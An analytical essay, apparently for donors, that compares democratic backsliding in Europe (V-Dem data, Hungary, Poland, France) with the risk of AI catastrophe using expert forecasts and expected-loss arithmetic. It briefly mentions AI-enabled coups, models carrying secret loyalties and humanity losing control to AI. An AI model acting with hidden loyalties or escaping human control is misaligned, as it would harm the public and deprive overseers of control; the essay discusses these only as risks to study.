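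80,000 Hours ranks AI-enabled power concentration very high, but it advises most people to keep the risk in mind for now and not to work on it directly, because the field is new and badly executed plans could backfire. It thinks working on the problem is probably the best option for the few people who are well placed to help. In *New 80k problem profile*, Hadshar explains that the danger includes automation that lowers the value of human labour and gives small groups large AI workforces. She also notes that power is already unequal, with almost six billion people living in countries without free and fair elections.

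Other effective altruists have defended liberal democracy by studying fanatical ideologies. One long essay on their forum argues that a fanatical regime can keep its engineers while losing the ability to question itself, so better technology increases the harm it can do. In the comments, a co-author defended the separation of powers, universal rights and the rule of law as the best protection. A sociologist from Indonesia objected that the United States, while presenting liberal democracy as a universal good, encouraged Indonesia's anti-communist massacres of 1965–66, which killed between 500,000 and a million people. The co-author replied that American officials had to hide what they did, and that a free press and open archives later exposed it. This is a good reason to value such institutions, but the exposure came too late to help the victims.

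The Dutch historian Rutger Bregman reaches a large European audience with both concerns. In the earlier lectures of his 2025 BBC Reith series, he attacked political elites as decadent and unserious. In the last one, at Stanford, he turned to the technology companies and warned about both democracy and AI in a single sentence, according to the Corporations and Society Initiative's *Rutger Bregman on Fighting For Humanity In the Age of the Machine*. He compared the present with the years after 1945, when Bertrand Russell, who gave the first Reith Lectures, was writing under the threat of the atomic bomb. Bregman called the Trump phenomenon fascism in an interview with New Statesman in January.

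Bregman connects AI and authoritarian power only loosely. He thinks social media have weakened people's attention and ties to one another and rewarded the shameless, and he fears AI will make this worse. People who cannot concentrate or trust each other are presumably easier to misgovern. But he does not explain how AI would help a ruler do without soldiers, workers or a successor.

Bregman offers a shared response to AI and authoritarian power. He recalls the nineteenth-century temperance movement, in which women and workers fought against the unrestricted sale of alcohol, and tells Silicon Valley that public anger about AI could become as fierce. Jedlička finds this kind of counter-movement missing from the scenarios of gradual decline. Someone inspired by Bregman could join a campaign against the AI companies or one against the far right, but would still have to decide how to divide her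 time between them.

### What the shared label leaves undecided

Most of the companies building the leading AI models are American, so work on coup prevention easily concentrates in the United States. Auditing a San Francisco company's model for secret loyalties might one day protect a European army that buys the same system, but it doesn't help a Slovak journalist whose public broadcaster has come under the government's control. Europeans can address parts of the problem themselves, such as the rules their police and armed forces follow when buying AI, but courts, newspapers and democratic parties would need help even if no ministry ever bought an AI system.

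Hungary's backsliding needed no advanced AI, so someone watching only for AI-enabled coups would have missed it. The clearest use of AI-based surveillance against a political gathering came late, in March 2025, when parliament banned Pride marches and allowed the police to identify participants with facial recognition. More than 100,000 people still marched in Budapest that June. Facial recognition can identify who attended, but the government still has to punish them, which is hard with a crowd of that size.

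The three mechanisms also call for different work at different times. Surveillance already helps rulers, but armies can automate only as fast as the machines improve, and the bargaining argument would not apply in full until human labour had lost most of its value. Two donors who accept all three mechanisms can therefore reasonably disagree about what to fund this year.

Some projects address both dangers, such as a lawsuit to establish that police may not use facial recognition at demonstrations, or a technical office that helps a parliament examine the government's AI systems. For these projects, it matters little which cause the donor has in mind. But most grants are more specialised. If a foundation with €10 million a year for European democracy renames the programme "AI and democracy" and then spends €8 million of it on testing American AI models, its courts and media projects lose that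 money.

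## How likely and how lasting democratic breakdown in Europe is

Comparing democratic breakdown with AI risk requires an estimate of how often European democracies fail and how long they take to recover. Most of the evidence comes from V-Dem's scores, and political scientists disagree about how much to trust them.

### How V-Dem measures democracy

V-Dem asks more than 4,200 experts, about three-quarters of them with doctorates, to rate countries on questions such as how hard the government tries to censor the media. Most questions have five possible answers, from 0 to 4. A strict expert may give a 2 where a lenient one gives a 3, so a statistical model estimates how strict and reliable each expert is, partly by comparing experts' ratings of the same invented countries. The model then produces a score with a margin of error.

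V-Dem then combines the scores into indices. Its electoral democracy index has five parts: clean elections, freedom of association, freedom of expression, elected officials and the right to vote.

Electoral democracy = ½ × (the five parts multiplied together) + ½ × (their weighted average)

In the average, the first three parts count for a quarter each and the last two for an eighth each. Because the parts are also multiplied together, weakness in one lowers the value of the others; for example, a free vote is worth less to people who cannot read criticism of the government.

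A country that scores 1 for elected officials and the right to vote, and 0.9 for the other three parts, has an index of about 0.83. If its score for freedom of expression alone drops to 0.6, the index falls to about 0.67, which is enough to count as an episode of autocratization even though nothing about the elections has changed. Nord and colleagues date Britain's recent decline from 2020 and attribute it largely to a fall in the freedom of expression and the media.

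### What the scores show for Europe

At the end of 2025, Nord and colleagues counted seven EU members in democratic decline: Croatia, Greece, Hungary, Italy, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia. Croatia, Italy, Slovakia and Slovenia were new to the list. Hungary was the only EU member they classed as an autocracy. Outside the EU, Serbia was a liberal democracy when its decline began and has been an electoral autocracy since 2014. But Greece's decline seemed to have paused, Romania's score rose slightly in 2025, and Poland was recovering.

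V-Dem's best-known figures sound much worse, but they describe the whole world and are very weak evidence about the chances of democracy in Austria or Spain. According to its 2025 report, 28% of the world's people lived in democracies in 2024, down from 51% in 2004. Most of that drop comes from India, which has almost 18% of the world's population and which V-Dem has counted as an autocracy since 2017. If India had kept its old classification, the 2024 figure would have been about 46%. In the 2026 report, the share is 26%.

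Four of V-Dem's five principal investigators contributed a commentary to its 2026 annual report in which they defend the data but call some of the report's conclusions overstated. They consider the lines between types of regime arbitrary. They also point out that the average country's score for electoral democracy fell only from 0.485 to 0.483 between 2024 and 2025, and that 175 of 179 countries showed no statistically significant change in liberal democracy that year. The large exception was the United States, which dropped from 0.75 to 0.57 on the index of liberal democracy in a single year. That drop gives Europeans a reason to doubt that an old, rich democracy can only decline slowly.

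### Are the experts too gloomy?

In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, the American political scientists Little and Meng tested whether the global decline in democracy also appears in measures that need no expert judgement, such as how well governing parties do in elections. They also looked at whether ruling parties had broken term limits and how many journalists had been killed, according to Democracy Digest's *Democratic backsliding is real, but hard to measure*. They found little sign of a decline over the past decade.

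Little and Meng discuss two explanations for the gap. Experts who keep reading about the crisis of democracy may have begun to give lower marks for the same conduct, in which case part of the decline they report isn't real. Or leaders may have switched to subtler methods that experts rightly mark down and simple counts miss.

V-Dem's researchers replied that the answer depends on what one means by democracy, and that easily counted facts are not a definitive measure of it. They did not find convincing evidence that their experts had become stricter. The Democratic Erosion Consortium's *A Guide to Measuring Democratic Erosion* (2025) describes a similar trade-off, in which subjective measures are more open to bias and objective ones can miss aspects of erosion that are hard to measure.

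A third group, Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues, tried to combine the two approaches in *Measuring Backsliding with Observables* by using observable facts to predict the scores experts would give. They still found a global decline, but it began later and was milder than in some of the original indices. This seems the most reasonable reading of the worldwide trend.

The dispute matters less for individual European countries. In their closing reply, *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng (2024) agree with their critics that backsliding and breakdown are happening in at least some places. Hungary shows why counting alone would not have found every case. Viktor Orbán broke no term limit, since Hungarian prime ministers have none, and his government did not kill journalists. It changed who owned the newspapers, who sat on the courts and how votes turned into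 seats. These changes can be seen in laws and company registers, without guessing at the mood of experts.

### Votes, office and damage

A far-right party can win votes without entering government, and can enter government without weakening institutions, although news reports often treat its election result as a measure of danger to democracy. The table compares recent national election results with V-Dem's classification at the end of 2025.

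| Country | Far-right vote | Place in national government | V-Dem's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 20.8% (2025) | None | Liberal democracy, no episode of decline |
| Austria | 28.8% (2024), first place | None since 2019 | Liberal democracy, no episode of decline |
| Finland | 20.1% (2023) | Junior partner since 2023 | Liberal democracy, no episode of decline |
| Netherlands | 23.5% (2023), first place | Largest partner, 2024–25 | Liberal democracy, no episode of decline |
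| Italy | 26.0% (2022), first place | Leads the government since 2022 | Liberal democracy, in decline |
| Greece | about 13% for three parties (2023) | None | Electoral democracy, in decline |

Finland and the Netherlands suggest that coalition partners, courts and short terms can limit the damage a far-right party does in office, but they are weak evidence about what such a party would do if it governed alone. V-Dem's threshold for an episode also excludes smaller losses, such as harsher treatment of asylum seekers. Greece and Britain show that a democracy can weaken under mainstream parties.

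Germany may be the next country where a far-right party turns its votes into power. The AfD came close to a majority in Saxony-Anhalt, so nearly all the other parties there have to cooperate, or at least tolerate one another, to keep it out of government. A German state controls its police and schools and can withdraw from the treaties that support public broadcasting, but it cannot change the federal constitution or appoint the federal government. An AfD state government could therefore seriously harm people in that state and the independence of its civil service while German democracy as a whole survived.

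France is a greater worry because its president has so much power. In a November 2025 Odoxa poll, Jordan Bardella, president of the far-right National Rally, led the first round of the 2027 presidential election with about 35% and beat every opponent tested in the run-off. Polls taken this early are often wrong. At a similar stage before the 2017 election, many people expected the conservative Alain Juppé to win, but he did not become his party's candidate.

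A President Bardella could dissolve the National Assembly but would still need a majority there to pass ordinary laws. The main danger is that he could use a referendum to change the constitution without parliament's consent, as Charles de Gaulle did in 1962. Most lawyers thought the constitution did not allow this, but the Constitutional Council declined to review the result. The National Rally has proposed the same route for its immigration policy. It is uncertain whether today's Council would stop such a referendum. If French democracy withstood the attempt, it might be no worse off than Italy's.

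### Hungary, from capture to defeat

Orbán's party, Fidesz, won 53% of the vote in 2010 and, because the electoral system favoured the winner, more than two-thirds of the seats. This let it rewrite the constitution without any other party's support. Most of what followed was legal under rules Fidesz had just made. The table shows the main steps and what an elected successor needs to reverse them.

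| Years | Institution | What Fidesz and its allies did | What reversal takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–11 | Constitutional Court | Changed how parliament nominates judges, cut the court's powers over budget laws and enlarged it from 11 to 15 judges | A constitutional amendment, or waiting for twelve-year terms to end |
| 2010 | Media regulator | Filled a new Media Council with their own candidates for nine-year terms | A two-thirds majority |
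| 2011–12 | Ordinary courts | Lowered judges' retirement age from 70 to 62 and gave a new office wide powers over appointments | A two-thirds majority, though judges appointed since then remain |
| 2011 | Electoral law | Redrew the districts and gave extra weight to the winner's votes | A two-thirds majority |
| 2016–18 | Private press | Bought newspapers, then handed more than 400 outlets to one foundation | New owners and readers, which no vote in parliament can supply |
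| 2021 | Universities | Moved most state universities to foundations, many with Fidesz politicians on their boards | A two-thirds majority |

Before passing its most important laws, Fidesz weakened the court that could have struck them down. It also moved faster than outside courts could. The EU's Court of Justice ruled against the early retirement of judges in November 2012, but by then others had taken many of the posts, and most of the removed judges did not return to their old positions. In 2014 Fidesz won only 45% of the vote but kept two-thirds of the seats. Nord and colleagues record a drop of 0.451 in Hungary's score on the index of liberal democracy since 2009, the largest in their group of countries whose decline did not follow a recent democratization.

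Orbán lost the election on 12 April 2026 and conceded the same evening. Péter Magyar's party, Tisza, won a little over half of the vote and more than two-thirds of the seats, helped by an electoral law that Orbán had designed to favour the largest party.

Orbán's defeat shows that Hungarians could still remove him by voting. Control of the media, the prosecutors and the state's advertising money was not enough to save an unpopular government in a bad economy. The result does not prove that Hungary had been a democracy all along, because the opposition sometimes wins in an electoral autocracy despite unfair conditions, as Zambia's did in 2021.

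Magyar's two-thirds majority lets him change almost everything in the table that depends on law. The president, Tamás Sulyok, whom Fidesz elected for a term lasting until 2029, can send a bill back once or refer it to the Constitutional Court, but he has no lasting veto. On election night Magyar called on him to resign. Removing the officials whom Fidesz appointed to long terms is harder. Magyar could dismiss them by amending the constitution, but he would then be using Orbán's method. If he waits, they can obstruct him for most of his term.

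Magyar's party may not give up this power. It can change the constitution alone, so parliament has few means of restraining him, and he belonged to Fidesz's circle until 2024. V-Dem's scores for 2026 will provide an early measure of Hungary's democratic recovery, but it will take years to see whether it lasts.

### Poland's slower repair

The Law and Justice party (PiS) damaged Poland's institutions during its eight years in power, but V-Dem classified the country as a democracy throughout. PiS took control of public broadcasting through a January 2016 law, and journalists it considered disloyal lost their jobs. It also refused to recognise judges the previous parliament had chosen for the Constitutional Tribunal and installed its own. In October 2023 Donald Tusk's coalition won enough seats to replace it.

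Tusk's new coalition government had a majority, but not a two-thirds majority. *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr, 2025) describes how the Tribunal obstructed the government's media reforms, and how President Andrzej Duda, a PiS ally, used his veto and the Tribunal to block bills meant to restore the court's independence. In June 2025 Karol Nawrocki, whom PiS supported, won the presidency with 50.9% of the vote, so an opponent of the government still holds the veto. The coalition lacks the three-fifths majority it needs to override him, and the next parliamentary election is in 2027.

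Tusk's government has sometimes acted quickly rather than cautiously. In December 2023 its culture minister used company law to dismiss the heads of the public broadcasters, bypassing the media council that PiS had created. Supporters saw this as the end of state propaganda, while critics, including some who disliked PiS, doubted that the minister had the legal power to do it.

Nord and colleagues report that Poland's score on the liberal democracy index has risen by 0.228 since 2022, although it remains below its 2015 level. Poland lost less than Hungary but had weaker means of repairing the damage. Recovery may therefore depend as much on the size of the election victory and the president's powers as on how severe the damage was.

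### Most recoveries come early, and many do not last

*When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) studied cases since 1900 in which a decline in democracy was closely followed by a related recovery. V-Dem calls these U-turns and allows at most five years between the end of the decline and the start of the recovery.

The V-Dem Institute reports that, from 1900 to 2023, 46% of the declines that began in democracies led to a breakdown and then a U-turn back toward democracy. Another 11% stopped before democracy broke down, according to Capacity4dev's *U-turns*, a summary on a European Commission website. The other 43% had neither outcome, though some are recent cases that may still recover.

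Over the last 30 years, democracy returned in a U-turn, where recovery soon follows decline, after 54% of breakdowns, or in 42% of all declines that began in democracies. Together, these figures imply that about 78% of such declines led to breakdown. Recovery typically began within about five years of the first decline. Hungary's change of government was unusually late, coming 16 years after Orbán took office.

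Bianchi and colleagues consider the optimism about U-turns dangerous. Of the 68 U-turns in V-Dem's data up to 2022, 36 happened in countries that were not democracies before or after. The category also covers very different events, such as the Netherlands' liberation from German occupation and South Korea's recovery from an overreaching president.

Their main finding is that restored democracies have been less likely to last since 1994. They count a recovery as enduring if the country's score for electoral democracy does not fall by more than 0.05 in the next five years. About 82% of recoveries before 1994 endured, but only two later ones did, in Mali and Malawi, and both countries became undemocratic in the sixth year. The published percentages do not quite match the case counts. Of the 21 later cases, five ended too recently to judge, which leaves two successes in 16.

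That result is bleak, but the test is strict. A fall of just over 0.05 is about half what V-Dem counts as an episode, so a country can fail the test and remain a democracy. Few of the countries are as rich as Poland or belong to anything like the EU, which can withhold billions of euros from a government that attacks its courts. On the other hand, AI-supported surveillance could make future recoveries harder than past ones.

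European cases still give the warning some support. Democracy Digest's *International support can fuel democratic resurgence* lists eight countries that V-Dem researchers had presented as examples of reversal. Three of them, Moldova, North Macedonia and Slovenia, are in Europe. Nord and colleagues judged that Moldova and Slovenia were in decline again by the end of 2025.

The two accounts are compatible. An authoritarian government in Europe has a fair chance of losing power within a decade or two, but the democracy that follows is likely to be weaker than before and at risk of another period of authoritarian rule. The chance of recovery is reassuring to someone who fears permanent loss, but repeated damage and repair is still bad enough to concern someone who cares about how people live over the next 20 years.

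Like Evelyn H., Bianchi and colleagues recommend protecting institutions before an authoritarian party wins. In 2024, for example, Germany wrote the structure of its Constitutional Court into the constitution, including the number of judges (16) and their twelve-year terms, so that a simple majority can no longer pack the court as Fidesz did.

### When the defence becomes a danger

Germany's constitution also allows the Constitutional Court to ban a party that seeks to abolish the free democratic order. Supporters of a ban on the AfD argue that a democracy need not wait until its enemies control the police. They point to the court's 2017 ruling on the NPD, a neo-Nazi party. The court found the party's aims unconstitutional but declined to ban it because it was too weak to achieve them. Supporters of an AfD ban argue that, by this reasoning, it makes little sense to spare a large party because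 it is popular.

Sceptics answer that 10.3 million people voted for the AfD in 2025, and that banning their party would confirm what it tells them about the elite. A ban could also fail. In 2004 Belgium's highest court upheld a racism judgement against organisations of the far-right Vlaams Blok. The party dissolved, re-formed within days as Vlaams Belang, and 20 years later was the second-largest party in Flanders. A government that excludes its rivals through the courts also sets a precedent for successors who may be less scrupulous.

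Two other cases have strengthened these doubts. In December 2024 Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of the presidential election because of alleged Russian interference, after the far-right outsider Călin Georgescu had come first. The authorities then barred him from the repeat election. The US vice president, JD Vance, attacked the court's decision in a speech in Munich in February 2025, saying that democracy left no room for "firewalls" against parties that many people support. In March 2025 a Paris court convicted Marine Le Pen of embezzling EU funds and banned her from standing for office for five years. The ban took effect immediately, although she could still appeal.

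These measures deserve separate judgements. When other parties refuse to form a coalition with the AfD, every vote still counts, and no party has a right to a coalition partner. But broad coalitions of parties with little in common often govern badly and leave the excluded party as the main opposition. A criminal conviction is legitimate if the same law applies to every politician. Annulling an election or banning a party takes a choice away from voters altogether, so it requires much stronger evidence that the public can examine. Romania's court at first published too little evidence to convince many of the people whose votes it had cancelled.

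The sceptics are right that such tools can damage democracy even when democrats use them. They are less convincing when they treat every form of exclusion as equally bad, or when they ignore what happened to the courts and the press in Hungary, where no one excluded Fidesz.

### A rough estimate of the odds

No forecaster appears to have published a current probability that democracy will break down in a particular European country. The nearest substitute is V-Dem's watchlist of countries close to its threshold for decline, which in 2026 includes three EU members: Bulgaria, Cyprus and Portugal. Its record is mixed. The previous watchlist included four of the ten new cases of decline in 2025, and two more were near misses. Britain and the United States were among the other four.

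Since the 2004 enlargement, EU members have accumulated about 600 years of membership in total, and V-Dem classifies one of them, Hungary, as no longer a democracy. At that rate, the chance of at least one breakdown among the 27 members in the next ten years is about 37%. This estimate is very rough because it rests on a single case, and the true figure could be anywhere from about 1% to more than 90%.

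A second method starts from the six EU democracies that were in decline at the end of 2025. Worldwide, 78% of democracies in decline over the last 30 years broke down, and at that rate four or five of the six would break down too. That is almost certainly too many, because the worldwide record includes countries with poorer economies, weaker courts and armies that stage coups. The first method probably gives too low a figure, since far-right parties are stronger now than they were for most of the period since 2004. Zero to two breakdowns in the EU over the next decade would fit both the record and the present trend.

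For any single country the odds are much lower, perhaps a few per cent in ten years on average, with Slovakia well above Denmark. If a breakdown did occur, Hungary's experience suggests planning for a decade or more of damage. Hungary dropped out of V-Dem's list of democracies after eight years under the government responsible, and voters took another eight years to remove that government.

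## How likely AI catastrophe is, and how the two risks look on one scale

Political scientists can count the democracies that have failed, but no AI catastrophe has happened, so estimates of AI risk come from asking people and from extending trends in the technology. The best-known early figures come from *The Precipice* (2020), by the philosopher Toby Ord. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a hundred years at 1 in 10 from AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. In an interview at the time, he said the AI figure combined two guesses, a 50% chance that people build something more intelligent than humanity this century and a 20% chance that they then lose control of their future. He warned that each estimate in the book could easily be three times too high or too low. The figures are Ord's own judgements, and other researchers have since asked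 thousands of people for theirs.

### When powerful AI might arrive

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), those tournaments were about geopolitics, so a strong record in them doesn't prove skill at predicting technology.

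FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's forecasts for AGI from April and May 2026. AGI meant a system on sale to the public that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. These answers imply an overall chance of roughly 20% by 2039. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

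A forecast of what a panel will agree on differs from a forecast of the event itself. FRI revised an earlier report after readers objected that it had blurred this difference, according to comments under its post *Introducing LEAP*. The panel may also underestimate AI progress. In the same survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. METR published a result of 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

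*Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report in the Hungarian business newspaper Portfolio, describes the latest survey of AI researchers by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. The group carried out the survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. It invited 19,874 researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and about 10% replied. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less.

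The respondents gave even odds that by 2042 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. When AI Impacts asked when machines could take over every occupation, the date was 2098. Occupations consist of tasks, so the 56-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view. The gap was even larger in the 2023 survey, more than 69 years, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). The same review mentions an old pattern in which forecasters put AGI about 15 to 25 years away, no matter when they make the forecast. The evidence for this pattern is thin, but FRI's 2050 and AI Impacts' 2042 both fit it.

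The AI Futures Project expects much faster progress. This small American group around Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which rapid AI progress may end in catastrophe. It forecasts when AI will reach the "automated coder" stage, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

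The simplest version of its method, from August 2026, needs three guesses. Kokotajlo thinks AI now makes engineers at these companies work twice as fast, that the gain beyond normal speed doubles every five months, and that an automated coder would mean working 20 times as fast. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, and puts the automated coder in spring 2028. If engineers today are only 1.04 times as fast, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible figure, the same calculation gives spring 2030. Much of the evidence for the doubling time comes from surveys of Anthropic's employees, who may overrate their own product.

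The project also compares events with its old scenario and finds that they are moving at 70–90% of the predicted speed. Its forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so they leave out any slowdown that governments might impose. They also change quickly. Kokotajlo's median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 by April, according to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November update titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". Among the forecasters included in *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026), nearly everyone who changed their forecast during 2025 moved it later, and everyone who changed it between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

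The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers in October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% of them said there is already a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is more cautious. Yoshua Bengio chaired it, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated its advisory panel. The report does not settle on one forecast. Progress up to 2030 could stop near its present level, slow down, continue steadily or accelerate dramatically, according to Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026). A donor can therefore reasonably plan for powerful AI within five years or within 30, but has little reason to be sure of either.

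### How likely people think a catastrophe is

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a catastrophe as an event in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. In May and June 2026, FRI's panel of experts estimated the chance that AI would directly cause one. They answered separately for a world where AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant and a world where it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work.

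| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Some forecasters thought smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before so many people died. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage.

AI Impacts asked a different question, about human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. This would include a future in which AI rules over a comfortable but powerless humanity, which FRI's question would not. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% the year before, and the mean was 18.3%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a mean of 16.2% for the same question in 2023, so the mean changed much less than the median.

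Elsewhere in the survey, AI Impacts asked which developments of the next 30 years deserve substantial or extreme concern. Around 70% of respondents chose authoritarian governments using AI to control their populations, and 46% chose powerful AI with badly set goals. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open-ended question. Researchers can worry more about a likely harm and still give a worse one a 10% chance.

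People inside the companies often give higher figures. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) cites two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% without naming a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if nobody regulates or slows development. These people know the systems well, but people who find the danger plausible are also more likely to take a job preventing it. The same kind of selection affects audiences. At a public event on the subject at Harvard, listeners gave an average of 50.5% before it began, three times the researchers' figure.

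Some of the most alarming headlines about AI risk rely on the lowest threshold for a catastrophe. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that 272 experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. But IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) explains that an outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or very large damage to democracy or privacy. A cyberattack that caused $100 billion in losses could meet that definition even if it killed almost no one.

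Even people who answer the same question disagree. Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors in Gothenburg said 60–80%, some called the risk low and the evidence very weak, and others thought nobody knew enough to give a number. In AI Impacts' survey, a quarter of respondents gave 1% or less and another quarter gave 25% or more. Hanania points to that spread in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* and says the field can't agree on anything, so an outsider has no consensus to trust.

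He is right that there is no consensus, but a donor still has to act on some probability. If she trusts the 1% camp and the 25% camp equally, she should use 13%. If she trusts the first nine times as much as the second, she should use 3.4%. Disagreement among experts is a reason to treat her estimate as uncertain, but she should arrive at a very low one only if she is nearly certain that the worried half is wrong.

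### One panel on both dangers

Forecasts about democracy are easier to check because researchers can compare them with many past breakdowns, though Hungary's is the only one in the EU.

FRI's panel is unusual in covering both dangers in one survey. The democracy question used the Economist Intelligence Unit's index, under which China and Russia are the only authoritarian states among the ten largest economies. The other eight are the United States, Germany, Japan, Britain, India, France, Italy and Canada. Without any assumption about AI, the median expert expected about the same number of authoritarian states in 2040. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight democracies would become authoritarian by 2040, because AI makes surveillance, censorship and repression easier.

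If all eight countries were equally at risk and independent of one another, each would need a chance of about 12% to produce that result. This is well above the few per cent in ten years that Europe's record suggests for an average EU member. But the forecast covers 14 years and assumes extraordinary technology, and the experts may have been thinking mainly of the United States or India. Countries also influence one another, so the 12% is only a rough conversion.

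The experts thought that, if progress is rapid, the loss of two large democracies by 2040 is several times as likely as the death of a tenth of humanity by 2050. Those deaths would be far worse, so comparing the two risks requires a common unit.

### Both risks in lost years

One possible unit is the person-year, or one year of one person's life at its usual quality. Someone who dies at 50 instead of 80 loses 30 person-years. Five people who each lose a fifth of their well-being for a year lose one person-year in total.

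Expected loss = probability × people affected × share of well-being lost × years

The numbers in this example are invented. A country of 84 million people, about the population of Germany, has a 5% chance of democratic breakdown. The breakdown would reduce its people's well-being by an average of 20% for 15 years. Some people, such as prisoners and those driven abroad, would lose much more, while many supporters of the government would notice little.

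Democracy: 5% × 84 million × 20% × 15 years = 12.6 million person-years

In an AI catastrophe, each of the world's 8.2 billion people would lose 30 years, for a total of 246 billion person-years. At a probability of 2%, the expected loss is 4.92 billion person-years, about 390 times the expected loss from the breakdown. The two expected losses would be equal if the probability of AI catastrophe were about 1 in 20,000, or 0.005%.

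The next table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others alone.

| Changed assumption | Expected loss, democracy | Expected loss, AI | AI probability at which the two are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6 million | 4.92 billion | 1 in 20,000 |
| Autocracy lasts 60 years | 50.4 million | 4.92 billion | 1 in 4,900 |
| Autocracy costs half of well-being | 31.5 million | 4.92 billion | 1 in 7,800 |
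| Breakdown spreads to 450 million people across the EU | 67.5 million | 4.92 billion | 1 in 3,600 |
| AI catastrophe kills one person in ten | 12.6 million | 492 million | 1 in 2,000 |
| AI catastrophe has a probability of 0.01% | 12.6 million | 24.6 million | 1 in 20,000 |

AI remains the larger risk in every row. It becomes the smaller one only if the first four changes apply together, because a 5% chance of 60 harsh years across the whole EU is an expected loss of 675 million person-years. That result combines a very pessimistic assumption about Europe with a fairly mild one about AI.

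The two risks are much closer in size over a shorter horizon. FRI's experts gave only a 0.08% chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity by 2030 if progress is slow. The expected loss from that is about 20 million person-years, not far above the loss from democratic breakdown, though the latter assumes a 5% chance of breakdown, which would be high for Germany before 2030. Someone who doubts that AI will advance quickly and considers only the next few years can reasonably judge the two dangers about equally large.

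The example describes a breakdown like Hungary's, but a fascist regime in Robert Paxton's sense might also start a war. If one breakdown in 20 led to a war that killed 50 million people, each losing 30 years of life, the expected loss would rise by 3.75 million person-years. That increase matters but is too small to change the ranking.

Some people will reject this unit because it counts freedom as a share of well-being, which implies that enough comfort could make up for living under a dictatorship. Many people who have lived under one would disagree. Doubling or tripling the 20% to reflect this objection still leaves AI risk well ahead at a 2% probability of catastrophe.

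### What a grant would have to achieve

A donor can at most reduce either risk. Suppose a grant cuts the danger to democracy by a hundredth, from 5% to 4.95%. That saves an expected 126,000 person-years. A grant for AI work saves as much if it cuts the risk of AI catastrophe from 2% to roughly 1.99995%, a relative reduction of about 0.0026%.

The strongest arithmetical point in favour of AI work is that the required effect is so small. But no experiment could distinguish an effect that small from zero. The example also doesn't show whether a real grant of a given size would achieve either reduction.

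Breakdown could also make an AI catastrophe more likely, for instance if the new government dismissed the officials who check AI systems. Suppose the breakdown raised the probability of catastrophe from 2% to 2.1%. Since 0.1% of 246 billion person-years is 246 million, a 5% chance of breakdown makes the expected loss 12.3 million. That is almost as much as the direct loss, so defending democracy would be worth nearly twice as much as first calculated. A breakdown in the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are, could plausibly have such an effect, but one in Slovenia probably could not.

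### If the breakdown never ended

The ranking can change again if some breakdowns become permanent. Suppose, with more invented figures, that a few of them led to a worldwide tyranny that lasted 10,000 years and reduced the well-being of 8.2 billion people by a fifth. The loss would be 16.4 trillion person-years. If more than about 0.6% of breakdowns ended this way, the expected loss would exceed the 4.92 billion person-years from AI. That percentage seems far too high for a single European country, but it is harder to dismiss for the state that controls the most capable AI.

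This calculation counts future generations for only one of the two risks, but after extinction nobody would live during those 10,000 years. If those missing lives count, the loss from extinction grows by 82 trillion person-years, and AI again comes first by a wide margin.

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether future people who are never born count. Some think that a life that never begins harms nobody, but that how people live once they exist matters very much. On that view, a permanent tyranny can be worse than extinction. A donor who holds this view and fears permanent tyranny could put preventing it first, though much of that work would be about AI.

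### Should small chances of vast losses decide?

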